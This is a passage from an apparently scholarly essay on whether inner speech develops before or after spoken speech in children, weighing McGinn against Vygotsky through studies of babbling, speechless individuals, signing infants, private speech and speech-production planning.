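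The two studies conflict less than the dispute suggests. Three-month-olds can group at least some consonants by ear, and infants who babble may later form categories that include how a consonant looks and feels to make. This is a problem for the enablement claim, though it does not refute it. Babbling lets children practice aloud before they can talk, and there is some evidence that this practice is useful, but nobody has comparable evidence for silent practice.

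Babbling also seems to affect how infants respond to real words. Lorenzini and Nazzi (2022), in *Early recognition of familiar word-forms as a function of production skills*, played familiar French words to thirty-two 11-month-olds. Some words, such as *gâteau* (cake), had consonants that French children produce early, and others, such as *chaussure* (shoe), had consonants they produce later. None of the infants could say any of the words. Yet how long they listened to the words with late consonants depended on how advanced their babbling was. The same was true of a group of 14-month-olds.

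Lorenzini and Nazzi infer that infants store information about mouth movements as part of a word. If they are right, a child's words include this information from the start, rather than being purely mental at first and connected to the mouth later. But as in the study of "b" and "d," the infants who babbled well may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to babbling.

They also describe recordings of 10- and 11-month-olds in which the more advanced babblers were more likely to produce consonants from the name of the object they were looking at. A baby who babbles "ba" while looking at a ball may be trying to say the word, weeks before its parents count it as one. Part of what looks like a silent stage may therefore contain attempts to speak that nobody recognizes. Researchers who want to show that a child used a word silently before saying it aloud will have to record the babbling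 too.

Brain scans offer little support for the idea that language develops first and only later becomes connected to the body. *Before the First Word* describes a study of 33 of the brain's long-distance pathways between two weeks and 24 months of age. At two weeks, several pathways for movement and hearing scored higher on a measure of nerve-fiber density than several pathways for language. Those language pathways then changed fastest. The researchers describe a first word as the product of many systems and do not claim that any one of them causes it.

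Choi and colleagues explain that a bundle of fibers called the arcuate fasciculus converts between the heard and spoken forms of speech and is already fairly mature at ten weeks. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (2019) reviews evidence that this route, the dorsal language stream, also supports inner speech. If so, speaking silently and connecting words with the mouth partly depend on the same fibers, and a child could hardly finish learning one before starting the other. But a scan can't show when a child first uses the pathway to speak silently, so it can't establish which comes first.

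### People who have never been able to speak

McGinn is right that a child who is mute but not deaf can learn a language by listening. The best-known evidence is a case the linguist Eric Lenneberg described in 1962, of a boy with congenital anarthria, an inability from birth to coordinate the muscles of speech. Stromswold and Lichtenstein (2017) retell the case in *The Relationship between Phoneme Production and Perception in Speech-Impaired and Typically-Developing Children*. The boy cried normally as a baby but never babbled. Later he grunted as he gestured, and he made noises like Swiss yodeling while he played.

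He still understood what people said to him. Lenneberg even gave him instructions on tape, so he could not get hints from a speaker's face or hands. A child can therefore understand a language without whatever babbling adds to hearing.

Stromswold and Lichtenstein tested how well such a child can tell similar words apart. The boy they tested was three years and five months old, had never babbled or cooed, and had no intelligible speech. They laid out 44 pictures of things with similar names, such as a goat and a coat, and asked him to point to one at a time. He got 42 right. For "hall" he chose a partly open door, and for "sore" an eye with a tear in it. Both mistakes came from misinterpreting the pictures rather than mishearing the words.

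Comprehension of this kind is compatible with every account of inner speech, since either boy might have talked silently to himself all day or never. Their cases show that a child can learn a language without speaking, but not that silent speech comes before speaking or normally causes it.

Bishop and Robson, in *Unimpaired Short-term Memory and Rhyme Judgement in Congenitally Speechless Individuals*, used tasks that come closer to inner speech. Ordinary adults remember a written list of words less well if the words sound alike or take a long time to say. These effects disappear when the adults have to keep saying something irrelevant aloud, and they also become worse at judging whether written words rhyme. The usual explanation is that talking occupies their speech system, so they can't silently repeat the words on the list. If silent repetition depends on being able to speak, people who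 have never spoken should perform like ordinary adults who have to talk during the task.

Bishop and Robson tested 48 people with cerebral palsy, of whom 12 could not speak, 12 had impaired speech and 24 served as a comparison group. Those who could not speak had unimpaired short-term memory and rhyme judgment. In *Accurate non-word spelling despite congenital inability to speak*, Bishop and Robson also found that such people could spell made-up words accurately. They could not have memorized these spellings, so they must have worked them out from the sounds.

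To decide whether "bear" and "chair" rhyme, a reader has to think of their sounds, because the spelling doesn't show it. So these people could bring the sounds of words to mind without ever having said one aloud. This is strong evidence against Ryle's view that people must learn to talk aloud before they can talk silently, at least if bringing a word's sound to mind and holding it there counts as talking silently. But it is equally consistent with McGinn's view and with the view that inner and outer speech normally develop together.

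Vygotsky's followers could reply that people who cannot speak often communicate by pointing to letters, words or symbols, and may have turned this outward language into inner speech. This seems a weak explanation of how they know what words sound like, because pointing to a symbol for a bear does not teach anyone that "bear" rhymes with "chair." It is a more plausible explanation of the habit of talking to oneself in sentences, which Bishop and Robson's tasks did not measure.

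Like the curare experiment, these results leave open the possibility that inner speech needs the brain's plans for moving the mouth, even if it doesn't need the mouth itself. Cerebral palsy can prevent the muscles from carrying out a plan that the brain has made correctly. McGinn makes a similar point in *Is Language in the Head?*, noting that a brain just like an English speaker's would send the usual commands to the speech organs.

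Children with verbal dyspraxia would provide a better test, because their difficulty seems to lie in planning speech movements. The boy Stromswold and Lichtenstein studied had this diagnosis, and he could hear the differences between words extremely well. But they also describe a study of four other children with dyspraxia who scored at or near chance even when they only had to recognize a rhyme. That study's researchers suspected that the children stored the sounds of words poorly, which would explain their trouble with both rhyme and speech. They did not think that being unable to say the words had caused the trouble with rhyme. Since children with the same diagnosis can differ so much, these few cases do not show whether inner speech can work without plans for speaking.

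Behaviorist Book Club's *Verbal short-term memory in individuals with congenital articulatory disorders* summarizes some contrary evidence from a 2006 study, in which people with both a congenital speech disorder and an intellectual disability apparently did not rehearse words silently. The intellectual disability alone could explain that result.

The case closest to McGinn's model is Richard Boydell, who had cerebral palsy and had never been able to speak. He learned English by listening and, later, by reading. When he was about thirty he received a typewriter that he could operate with his foot, and within days he was writing fluent letters. Fourcin (1975), in *Language development in the absence of expressive speech*, used this and other cases of congenital anarthria to argue that understanding language is more basic than expressing it.

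Hardly anyone could learn to compose good English prose in a few days, so Boydell must have been able to do most of it beforehand. Presumably he had been putting sentences together silently for years. If so, his inner speech came long before any comparable outward language, and he connected it to a part of the body that McGinn did not mention.

This shows that the order McGinn describes is possible, but not that ordinary children follow it, since they have working mouths and start using them at once. Nor does it prove that Boydell's silent practice made his letters possible. He may have learned English thoroughly by listening and reading, and drawn on that knowledge directly when he typed. To find out, we would need to know how much he had talked to himself, and whether people who do so less find it harder to start writing.

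### A baby who could not make sounds

The people in Bishop and Robson's study never learned to talk, so we can't learn from them whether silent speech helps children learn to talk. Children who lose their voice for a while and then regain it are more informative. This can happen after a tracheostomy, in which surgeons open the windpipe below the larynx to help a child breathe. Air then leaves through the opening instead of passing the vocal cords, so the child can make little or no sound.

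John Locke and Dawn Pearson reported such a case in 1990. The girl was largely voiceless from about 5 to 20 months of age, so she missed the whole period when babies usually babble and say their first words. She could hear normally, and her understanding of language was close to normal for her age. She therefore had 15 months to listen and, if McGinn is right, to practice silently.

After doctors removed the tube, she produced only about a tenth of the well-formed syllables that Locke and Pearson would have expected from a child of her age. She used few different consonants, most of them made with the lips. Her speech was far behind her understanding. If children learn to speak mostly through silent practice, she should have needed only a short time to connect her words to her mouth.

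This is evidence against a strong version of the enablement claim, that a child who has mastered language silently has little left to learn. The girl seems to have needed practice with her own voice. But silent practice could have helped her with something else, such as thinking of the right word quickly, and Locke and Pearson did not test that. A child who has been seriously ill for over a year may also be slow to talk for other reasons.

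Lenneberg had described a child who did much better after a six-month tracheostomy. Doctors closed the opening when the child was 14 months old, and within about a day the child was making the babbling sounds typical of that age. Lenneberg concluded that babies do not need to practice or hear their own voices to babble. The two cases may not conflict, because the girl had been silent for much longer and had reached the age when children are expected to say words and not just syllables.

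We can't tell from either case whether the child was silently saying anything while the tube was in place. If the girl was naming things to herself at 15 months, her inner speech came before her outer speech, but only because the tube prevented outer speech. Researchers could use the silent picture tests with children who have a tracheostomy to find out which names come to a child's mind before the tube comes out, and then see whether the child says those words sooner than other words it understands equally well. Even a handful of children could provide useful evidence about enablement, because the comparison would be between words within each child.

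### Whether babies sign before they talk

Babies who grow up with signing parents can produce words with their hands, which most babies control better than their tongues. If babies have words ready before they can pronounce them, signing babies should produce their first words earlier than speaking babies.

In 1983, the American psychologist John Bonvillian and his colleagues reported that young children of deaf parents produced their first recognizable sign at an average of about eight and a half months. Most hearing children say their first word at around twelve months. The signers also seemed to reach ten signs a couple of months before speakers usually reach ten words.

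It is hard to decide when a baby's hand movement counts as a sign. The American Sign Language sign for "milk" involves squeezing a fist, and all babies open and close their hands. A hopeful parent may mistake this movement for the sign, just as other parents hear "mama" in a babble. Hearing babies who have never seen a sign language also wave and point before they talk, and nobody counts these gestures as words.

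Laura-Ann Petitto, a psychologist who studies sign language, argued that the advantage of signs over words disappears if researchers judge both by the same standards. In 1991 she and Paula Marentette reported that deaf infants who see signing also babble with their hands, repeating parts of signs without apparent meaning. Some supposed early signs could be this kind of babbling.

Bonvillian's later work supports part of this criticism. In 1991 he and Raymond Folven again found recognizable signs at about eight months. But the children did not use signs to name new things until they were over a year old, about when hearing children start naming things aloud. Their earlier signs were mostly imitations or parts of familiar routines.

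Richard Meier and Elissa Newport reviewed the evidence in 1990. They thought that signers probably have an advantage of a month or two with their first signs, but found no good evidence of one by the time children start combining signs. This seems the most reasonable reading because it explains why researchers keep finding early signs without treating every movement of a baby's hand as a word.

A small advantage for signing would partly fit the precedence claim, because it would suggest that hearing babies know some words a little before they can pronounce them. But a baby can know a word without silently saying it, so the advantage would not be evidence of inner speech. It would not be evidence for enablement either, because early signers might have had less to learn about moving their hands.

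Signing children show no head start in combining words, which is a bigger problem for McGinn's suggestion that silent language may develop faster because it does not have to wait for muscle control. If only a clumsy mouth keeps a hearing 15-month-old from saying sentences it already forms silently, such as "dog want ball," then a signing child, whose hands are easier to control, should combine signs well before speaking children combine words. Signing two words in a row may be harder than it looks, which could hide a small advantage, but a well-developed silent language should produce a large one.

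## How talking aloud to oneself turns into silent speech

In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), Vygotsky argued that children first talk to other people, then talk aloud to themselves, and only later talk to themselves silently. This order is easier to study than McGinn's because the middle stage is audible.

*Private Speech and Inner Speech in Typical and Atypical Development* (Lidstone, 2010) gives the example of a seven-year-old boy doing a puzzle while an experimenter watches. The boy wonders aloud about an arrow, decides on a yellow one, complains that he doesn't have enough, then says he has another. Most young children talk like this. Piaget and Vygotsky disagreed about what the talk is for and what happens to it as children grow up.

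### Two explanations of the same talk

Piaget recorded two six-year-olds at school for a month and collected 1,400 remarks from each. He classed 37% of one child's remarks and 39% of the other's as "egocentric," meaning that the child did not try to take a listener's point of view. Psychologists now call this private speech. Sometimes the children repeated words for fun, and sometimes they described what they were doing. Often several children talked side by side without listening to each other.

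Piaget thought that young children start out absorbed in their own wishes and only gradually learn to take account of other people. He saw private speech as a symptom of being partway through this change. In his view, it did nothing for the child and died out as the child became more sociable.

Vygotsky thought that speech is social from the start. A mother might help her son with a jigsaw by asking, "Where does the blue piece go?" Later he might ask himself the same question aloud, and later still, silently. Vygotsky compared the disappearance of private speech to a child no longer counting on their fingers but still counting in their head.

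Vygotsky thought that children's talk to themselves changes in purpose and form before it becomes silent, whereas Watson thought it simply gets quieter. At three, children talk to themselves much as they talk to others. By seven, they abbreviate so much that other people can hardly follow them. A child looking for a yellow piece already knows what it is looking for and can just say "yellow." Piaget's theory implies that private speech should become easier to understand as children become more sociable, but Vygotsky reported that it became harder to understand as it became rarer. Later researchers have also found some of this abbreviation.

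### Vygotsky's experiments

Vygotsky wanted an experiment to decide between the two theories. If children talk to themselves because they aren't yet sociable enough, they should do it more when they have nobody to adapt to. If they do it because they haven't fully separated talking to themselves from talking to others, they should do it less under those conditions. So he measured how much children talked to themselves in an ordinary group and then changed the situation.

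| What Vygotsky changed | How he changed it | Private speech compared with the ordinary group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether other children could understand | He put the child among deaf children or children who spoke another language | None in most cases, and about an eighth in the rest |
| Whether other children were taking part | He put the child with strangers, at a table in the corner, or alone | About a sixth |
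| Whether the child could make itself heard | He used a large hall or loud music, or told the child to whisper | A little under a fifth |

These are large effects in the direction Vygotsky predicted, and Piaget's theory is hard to reconcile with any of them. However, a child among strangers may talk less out of shyness, and telling children to whisper will reduce audible talk whatever its purpose. Vygotsky also reported averages without saying how many children he tested.

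McGinn is more interested in another possibility, that some of the children kept talking to themselves silently. Vygotsky assumed that a child who stopped talking aloud had stopped talking to itself, but his experiments could not distinguish this from a switch to inner speech.

Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in a review also called *Inner Speech*, describe a more recent study of three- and four-year-olds doing an unfamiliar sorting task. The children commented aloud on what they were doing more often when somebody else was in the room, as Vygotsky would expect. But they made mumbled and unfinished remarks about as often when they were alone. Perhaps only the clear comments were still partly for an audience.

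### How private speech changes with age

Children start talking to themselves at around two or three, soon after they begin to talk fluently. In 1968 Lawrence Kohlberg and his colleagues reported that private speech peaks at about five. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* puts the peak between four and seven.

Kohlberg and his colleagues also watched children make designs out of stickers and found that the kind of talk changed with age. Five-year-olds mostly described what they were doing, six-year-olds mostly talked to guide themselves, and eight- and nine-year-olds mostly muttered. The researchers concluded that children at first talk as if to an audience and later talk only to themselves.

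Laura Berk and Ruth Garvin objected that nobody can reliably tell whether a child's remark describes an action or guides it. A girl who says "red one here" as she reaches for a red sticker might be doing either. Lidstone notes that later research gives only limited support to Vygotsky's claim that such remarks gradually move from accompanying an action to coming before it. Berk therefore used simpler categories: irrelevant chatter, audible talk about the task, and talk about the task that was hard to hear, including whispers and silent lip movements. In her observations of children doing mathematics, third-graders used less audible talk and more muttering than first-graders. Studies that followed the same children for six months or more found a similar shift.

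A 2003 study by Adam Winsler and Jack Naglieri tested a much wider range of ages, from 5 to 17. Whispering and muttering rose from 13.4% among five-year-olds to 28.2% among nine-year-olds, then fell again. This is the pattern we would expect if muttering is a stage between talking aloud and talking silently, although Gregory (2022), in *How not to decide whether inner speech is speech*, calls it a striking complication for Vygotsky's theory. A bigger complication is that about 15% of the 16- and 17-year-olds still talked to themselves during the task, although only 5% said that they had.

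Private speech also increases when a task gets harder. Vygotsky and his colleagues asked children to draw and then made the drawing difficult. One child who could not find a blue pencil told himself that he would use the red one and wet it to make it darker, and then did so. Another child's pencil broke by accident while he was drawing a streetcar. He muttered "It's broken," picked up some watercolors, and painted a streetcar that had been in an accident. Later researchers found more private speech on harder versions of the Tower of London, a puzzle in which children move rings between pegs to match a pattern.

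Children might talk more during a hard task only out of frustration. The streetcar drawing suggests that talking does more than express frustration, since the boy's remark seems to have given him the idea for a new picture, but he might have had the idea anyway. Winsler and Naglieri found that five-year-olds who talked aloud more did better, but among older children, talking more was not linked to doing better. This fits the idea that talking aloud helps until children can do the same thing silently, though the five-year-olds who talked most may have been the most interested in the task.

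Some evidence supports the link with conversation. In a 1997 study by Winsler, Rafael Diaz and Ignacio Montero, an experimenter helped preschoolers with a task whenever they got stuck. When the help worked, children talked to themselves more on the next attempt, and those who did were more likely to succeed. Vissers, Tomas and Law (2020), in *The Emergence of Inner Speech and Its Measurement in Atypically Developing Children*, report that deaf children with deaf mothers sign to themselves more, and in a more mature way, than deaf children with hearing mothers. Deaf mothers are more likely to sign fluently, so their children have probably had more conversations. McGinn could accept this, since his model also starts from other people's language.

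Lidstone finds it particularly convincing that children talk to themselves less when they repeat a task after a few days. This is a problem for Piaget's view that such talk fades as children become more sociable, since they can hardly have become much more sociable in that time. Lidstone also infers that the talk has become silent, but a child who has mastered a puzzle may no longer need words at all. Someone who has tied their shoelaces a hundred times usually does it without talking through it, even silently.

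A better way to look for silent speech is to disrupt it. Lidstone and her colleagues asked children between 7 and 10 to solve Tower of London puzzles while repeating a word, which makes it hard to say anything else, even silently. The children solved as many puzzles as they did while tapping a foot. But another group, told to plan their moves in advance, did worse when repeating a word, especially the children who normally talked to themselves most. So words seem to help children plan. However, repeating a word also stops children from talking aloud, and losing audible speech may have hurt their performance more than losing inner speech. It would be useful to know how much the task disrupted children who usually worked silently.

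### When children begin to rehearse silently

People often use inner speech to repeat a list they want to remember. In 1966 John Flavell, David Beach and Jack Chinsky studied when children start doing this. They laid out seven pictures, including an apple, a comb and an owl, and pointed to some of them in order. The child then had to point to the same pictures in the same order, which required no speech. On some trials the child first waited 15 seconds in a toy space helmet with the visor down, so that an observer who had practiced lip-reading could watch the child's mouth without being noticed. The observer didn't know which pictures the child was trying to remember.

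Only two of the 20 five-year-olds tested ever seemed to name the pictures, compared with 12 of the 20 seven-year-olds and 17 of the 20 ten-year-olds. Many psychologists concluded that children start to rehearse at about seven.

In *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with nearly a thousand children. They added six-year-olds and replaced the American flag and the pipe with a plain flag and a pencil.

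| Age | Named pictures at least once, 1966 | Named pictures at least once, 2021 | Named pictures on at least half the trials, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 76% | 40% |
| 6 | not tested | 89% | 56% |
| 7 | 60% | 93% | 66% |
| 10 | 85% | 94% | 77% |

Older children still named the pictures more often, but most five-year-olds did it too. Part of the difference from 1966 may be that the new study had 16 trials instead of six, which gave each child more chances to name a picture. That can't be the whole explanation, because 40% of the five-year-olds named pictures on at least half of their trials. Five- and six-year-olds who named pictures also remembered longer sequences, and the benefit seemed about the same at both ages. The researchers did not choose which children would name the pictures, though, so children with better memories may have been more likely to name them.

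These figures mostly reflect children talking aloud. Observers also counted silent lip movements, but they heard words much more often. They would have counted a child who rehearsed without any lip movement as not naming anything.

Elliott and colleagues asked all the children how they had remembered the pictures. Among those whom nobody had seen or heard naming a picture, 7 of 46 five-year-olds said they had used words, compared with 12 of 14 ten-year-olds. A good part of this difference may come from older children being better able to describe what they did. Among children who had been observed naming pictures, only 26% of the five-year-olds mentioned doing so, compared with 89% of the ten-year-olds. If the quiet five-year-olds failed to report their words as often as the talkative ones did, perhaps half of them were rehearsing silently, but this is a very rough guess because it rests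 on the seven who reported using words.

Researchers have also looked for silent rehearsal in the mistakes children make. Children who silently name pictures to remember them should confuse a cat, a bat and a hat more than pictures whose names sound different. Children usually start to show this effect at about seven. But Christopher Jarrold and Rebecca Citroen argued in 2013 that younger children remember so few pictures that similar names can hardly lower their scores further. They found that the effect grew with age even when children heard the words and didn't have to name pictures themselves. The effect's appearance at about seven may therefore not reflect a sudden change in how children remember.

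By the age of five, many children deliberately use words to remember things, and no one has shown that they have to speak aloud to do it. The four-year-olds Khan studied apparently did not silently name pictures to remember them, which suggests that the habit may not begin much earlier.

The ten-year-olds pose a different problem for Vygotsky's account. By that age, private speech has usually become much rarer during puzzles, but these children named pictures more than any other group, mostly audibly. If self-directed speech simply went silent in the early school years, they should have been the quietest group. It seems more likely that children switch to silent speech at different times for different tasks, and keep talking aloud when it is useful and nobody minds.

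### Gregory's doubts

Vygotsky supported his theory partly with other people's research, and Gregory tried to trace it. Vygotsky says that when adults thought aloud in one of Watson's experiments, they sounded strikingly like young children talking to themselves. The nearest thing Gregory could find was a passage in which Watson observes that some adults move their lips or talk while thinking. Vygotsky also says that he asked older children what they had been thinking when they paused silently over a problem, and that their answers were much like what younger children say aloud. The report he cites is barely a page long and doesn't give the children's ages or mention asking them anything. Vygotsky was dying of tuberculosis as he wrote, which may explain the missing references.

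These gaps matter less now because, as Gregory accepts, later research on private speech has generally confirmed the pattern Vygotsky described.

Gregory's main objection would stand even if all of Vygotsky's observations were correct. He distinguishes the claim that inner speech replaces private speech from the claim that inner speech is private speech done silently. When a family switches from letters to telephone calls, the calls replace the letters and serve the same purpose, but no letter has turned into a call. Similarly, children might stop talking aloud to themselves and start imagining the sounds of speech. They would use these images to solve the same problems, and the images could be just as abbreviated. Researchers would then observe everything Vygotsky observed, but inner speech would be a kind of imagination rather than speech.

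This seems right, but a defender of Vygotsky does not need to show that inner speech is real speech. Vygotsky's order of development would be correct if children learned to guide themselves silently by first doing it aloud, whatever silent guidance turned out to be. Similarly, someone who imagines playing a piano piece isn't playing it, yet they may be able to imagine it so well only because they have practiced on a piano. Vygotsky also thought that speech changes in important ways as it becomes silent, since he insisted that inner speech has its own syntax and is "not speech minus sound."

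Some evidence connects talking aloud to oneself with silent speech. A 2006 study by Al-Namlah, Fernyhough and Meins found that children who talked to themselves more during the Tower of London puzzle were also more likely to confuse pictures whose names sounded alike. So the children who used words aloud for one task tended to use them silently for another. But perhaps some children rely on words more than others, and use them both aloud and silently from the beginning.

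Even the claim that inner speech *replaces* private speech is harder to support than Gregory acknowledges. Inner speech can replace private speech at age seven only if it was absent, or at least much less common, at four. Researchers have good counts of audible talk at both ages, but for inner speech they have often had to rely on whispers and lip movements, which don't show how much four-year-olds talk to themselves silently.

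To test the connection more directly, researchers could teach five-year-olds a new kind of puzzle and randomly assign half of them to talk themselves through it aloud for a week. The other half would get the same instructions and amount of practice, but would hold a straw between their lips while practicing. Afterwards, all the children would solve puzzles without talking themselves through them, sometimes while repeating an irrelevant word. If talking aloud is how children learn to guide themselves silently, repeating the word should disrupt the children who had practiced aloud more than the others. If both groups relied on silent words equally, practicing aloud would seem less important than Vygotsky thought.

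### Toddlers talking alone in bed

Researchers have recorded plenty of the self-directed monologue that McGinn suggests looking for. The linguist Ruth Weir put a microphone near the crib of her son Anthony when he was about two and a half, and described the results in *Language in the Crib* (1962). Alone in the dark, he sometimes sounded as if he were doing exercises from a language textbook, saying "what color," then "what color blanket," then "what color mop." Nobody was there to answer, and he doesn't seem to have wanted an answer.

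The psychologist Katherine Nelson and her colleagues studied a girl called Emily in *Narratives from the Crib* (1989). Emily's parents recorded her at bedtime from the age of 21 months until she was three. After they left the room, she talked to herself about what had happened that day or what her father had just told her would happen the next day. Her speech was often longer and more complex than when she talked with her parents.

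McGinn could cite both children as support for his view. Anthony was playing with strings of words, as McGinn imagines children doing silently. Emily produced some of her best sentences when she had nobody to communicate with, which fits the idea that language is mainly for thinking. Perhaps both children had been doing this silently for a long time, and the recordings caught only what they said aloud.

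Vygotsky's followers can explain the recordings just as easily. Emily repeated and reworked what her father had said, so on their view she was turning a conversation with him into one with herself. In a few years she would presumably do the same thing silently.

Both explanations fit because the recordings begin after Emily and Anthony had been talking to other people for months. Nobody can tell from the tapes whether silent speech came before their first words. Starting the recordings earlier wouldn't help much, because a child who says a new kind of sentence perfectly the first time might have practiced it silently or might only have listened carefully.

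Bedtime talk is nevertheless hard for each theory to explain. Vygotsky found that children nearly stopped talking to themselves when he isolated them, but toddlers talk at length alone in bed. A familiar bed is very different from a table in the corner of a strange room, and toddlers may think their parents can still hear. Or perhaps they are practicing the language, which does not require even an imaginary listener. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough list language practice among several uses of private speech that Vygotsky's theory leaves out.

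Anthony practiced out loud, which is a difficulty for McGinn. If Anthony could already run through "what color mop" silently, it is not obvious why he said it aloud. This is not a strong objection, because adults who can talk silently also sometimes talk aloud when they are alone. But it does mean that at least some of the practice by which children learn to build sentences is audible, and that any silent practice would be in addition to it.

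### Whether the two accounts conflict

McGinn and Vygotsky may be talking partly about different things. A two-year-old could think of the word "cat" before private speech develops, and an eight-year-old's silent planning could still grow out of private speech.

Vygotsky drew a similar distinction. He noted that some writers used "inner speech" for verbal memory, such as silently reciting a memorized poem, and he thought this was a different process from the one he was studying. He would probably have classed the two-year-old's silent "cat" as memory. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough largely agree. They accept that very young children can hold the sounds of words in mind, and that children therefore can't need private speech to begin thinking in words. But they say that Vygotsky was asking how children come to use language to control what they do.

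This is a sensible way to reconcile the evidence, but it means dropping part of Vygotsky's account. He thought private speech becomes quieter partly because children are learning to think of words without pronouncing them. If two-year-olds can already do that, it isn't what changes between three and seven. People who have never been able to speak can also bring the sounds of words to mind. So in these years children must mostly be learning how to use silent words, and Vygotsky's followers still have to explain why children would need to practice that aloud.

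McGinn would have to give up more, because his model needs silent assertions and questions, not just names that come to mind. His account conflicts with Vygotsky's over whether children learn to tell themselves things silently only after they have done so aloud. If they do, Vygotsky is right about the kind of inner speech that McGinn cares about most.

The evidence on that point slightly favors Vygotsky. Children talk themselves through puzzles aloud for years before they mostly do it silently, and researchers have no comparable evidence that one-year-olds silently tell themselves anything. But most of the evidence concerns planning and memorizing, which are demanding uses of language. To rehearse a list, a child has to realize that repeating words helps with remembering them. A one-year-old who doesn't know this could still silently comment that there is a dog.

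Once children have both inner and outer speech, they also seem to turn each into the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that people keep doing this throughout their lives. For example, a woman assembling a wardrobe may work in silence until a screw doesn't fit, mutter "so that's the long one," and then go quiet again. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single direction of change in older children and adults.

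One-year-olds who have barely begun to talk are a different case, because one kind of speech may appear in them before the other. The experiment in which a toddler keeps the word "duck" ready for a game would test this. If toddlers could keep a word ready like this before they had ever talked themselves through anything aloud, Vygotsky would be wrong about deliberate silent speech as well as about silent words.

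## Whether adults say things inwardly before saying them aloud

McGinn also argues from how adults talk. He points out that people plan what to say before they say it aloud, constructing "in silence a pre-formed string of words," often only milliseconds ahead. He counts this planning as a form of inner speech, so on his view adults speak inwardly before they speak outwardly, and children learn to speak in the same order.

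Adults certainly plan their words before saying them, but it is less clear that they plan by saying the words to themselves. Even if they do, children might not learn inner speech before they learn to speak aloud.

### From a picture of a sheep to the word "sheep"

The best-known account of this planning comes from the Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt. *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) divides producing a word into stages. *The spatial and temporal signatures of word production components* (Indefrey and Levelt, 2004) estimates how long each stage takes when someone names a familiar picture. People typically start to say the name about 600 milliseconds after seeing the picture.

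| Stage | Duration | Time since the picture appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea to express | 175 milliseconds | 175 milliseconds |
| Choosing the word | 75 milliseconds | 250 milliseconds |
| Retrieving the word's sounds | 80 milliseconds | 330 milliseconds |
| Arranging the sounds into syllables | 125 milliseconds | 455 milliseconds |
| Planning the mouth movements | 145 milliseconds | 600 milliseconds |

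Suppose a woman is naming a drawing of a sheep. The drawing probably also brings to mind the ideas of a goat and an animal, but she settles on the idea of a sheep. Next she selects the word, which gives her its grammar, such as its being a noun, but not its sounds. People with a word on the tip of their tongue seem to get stuck here. She then retrieves "sh," "ee" and "p" and arranges them into a syllable. "Sheep" has only one syllable, but in longer words a sound can move between syllables. The "t" in "persist" ends the second syllable, while in "persisting" it starts the third. Levelt and his colleagues concluded that speakers work out syllables afresh each time. Finally, the woman plans how to move her mouth and says "sheep."

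Psychologists worked out much of this order by playing distracting words to people who were preparing to speak. People preparing to say "sheep" are slower if they hear "goat," which is related in meaning, and faster if they hear "sheet," which sounds similar. The effect of "goat" peaks earlier, which suggests that people choose a word before they retrieve its sounds.

The timings are rough. Nobody has measured the last stage directly, so Indefrey and Levelt estimated it by subtracting the other stages from a total of 600 milliseconds. Young adults often take longer than that to name a picture, and some groups take more than a second, according to *ERP topographic analyses from concept to articulation in word production studies*. The stages may also overlap. *Early Parallel Activation of Semantics and Phonology in Picture Naming*, which used recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, reports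 that a word's meaning and its sounds became active early and in parallel. These disputes hardly affect McGinn, since on every account people retrieve a word's sounds before they say it.

### Whether the plan is a silent utterance

The best reason to call the plan inner speech is that people can catch mistakes in it. A man who means to say "sheep" may get as far as the "g" of "goat" and stop. It would take him an estimated 350 to 400 milliseconds to hear the mistake, recognize it and stop, but speakers sometimes stop sooner. Levelt proposed that people listen to their plans with the same system they use to understand other people. By Indefrey and Levelt's estimates, the woman could start checking "sheep" after about 355 milliseconds, a quarter of a second before she says it. Levelt called what she would be checking inner speech.

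But people may be able to check what they plan to say without hearing it in their heads. Huettig and Hartsuiker describe people with aphasia who understood speech fairly well but were bad at catching their own errors, and one patient with the opposite pattern. If people checked their plans by listening to them, we would expect the two abilities to fail together. Other experiments support Levelt's explanation, so the question is unsettled.

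People also rarely plan every word of a sentence before they start saying it. In conversation they produce two or three words a second, so they must often prepare one word while still saying another. They can even start a long word before they have planned all the movements needed to say it. A man who says "I'd have been here earlier, but the train was late" has probably not put together "the train was late" by the time he says "I'd."

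People sometimes compose a whole sentence silently before saying it. An employee about to ask for a raise might silently rehearse, "I'd like to talk about my salary." This is clearly inner speech that comes before outer speech. But when she says the sentence aloud, she still has to retrieve the sounds and plan the movements that produce them. Rehearsing a sentence, which people do only occasionally, is therefore different from the planning they do every time they talk.

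She also had to plan the silent sentence. *Inner speech slips exhibit lexical bias, but not the phonemic similarity effect* (Oppenheim and Dell, 2007) describes inner speech as produced in the same way as outer speech, except without articulation. To say "salary" silently, the employee has to choose the word and retrieve its sounds. If that preparation were already a silent utterance, she would have to say "salary" silently before she could say it silently, which is the kind of regress Ryle warned about.

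A better account is that silent and spoken words start out the same and then diverge. Loevenbruck and Baciu (2026), in *Grounding inner speech diversity in the dynamics of speech production-perception control*, propose that people normally predict how their words will sound and feel as they prepare to speak. Inner speech occurs when they interrupt this process before moving the mouth, which makes the predictions conscious. A late interruption leaves something like a full voice in the head, and an early one leaves the compressed inner speech that Vygotsky described. On this model, someone who simply talks doesn't interrupt the process, so they don't produce a silent version first.

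Some evidence suggests that inner and outer speech diverge well before the mouth moves. In a picture-naming study by Stephan and colleagues, the recordings for silent and spoken naming differed between about 300 and 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared. According to Levelt's timetable, people are retrieving and arranging sounds during this period. But this difference, too, may reflect only the effort of holding back a spoken answer.

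### Slips in silent speech

People make slips of the tongue in silent speech too. Anyone who silently repeats "thirty-seven silver thistles" a few times will probably say "thilver" at some point. If silent speech were just the plan for spoken speech, it should go wrong in the same ways.

Oppenheim and Dell asked 48 adults to repeat tongue twisters such as "lean reed reef leech" in time with a metronome, either aloud or silently, and to stop and report any slip. When people talk aloud, they are more likely to make a slip if it produces a real word, so "reef" turns into "leaf" more easily than "wreath" turns into "leath." They are also more likely to swap similar sounds, so "reef" becomes "leaf" more easily than it becomes "beef."

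| Slips people reported | Aloud | Silently |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a real word | 48 | 36 |
| Produced a non-word | 21 | 20 |
| Swapped similar sounds | 66 | 39 |
| Swapped dissimilar sounds | 36 | 52 |

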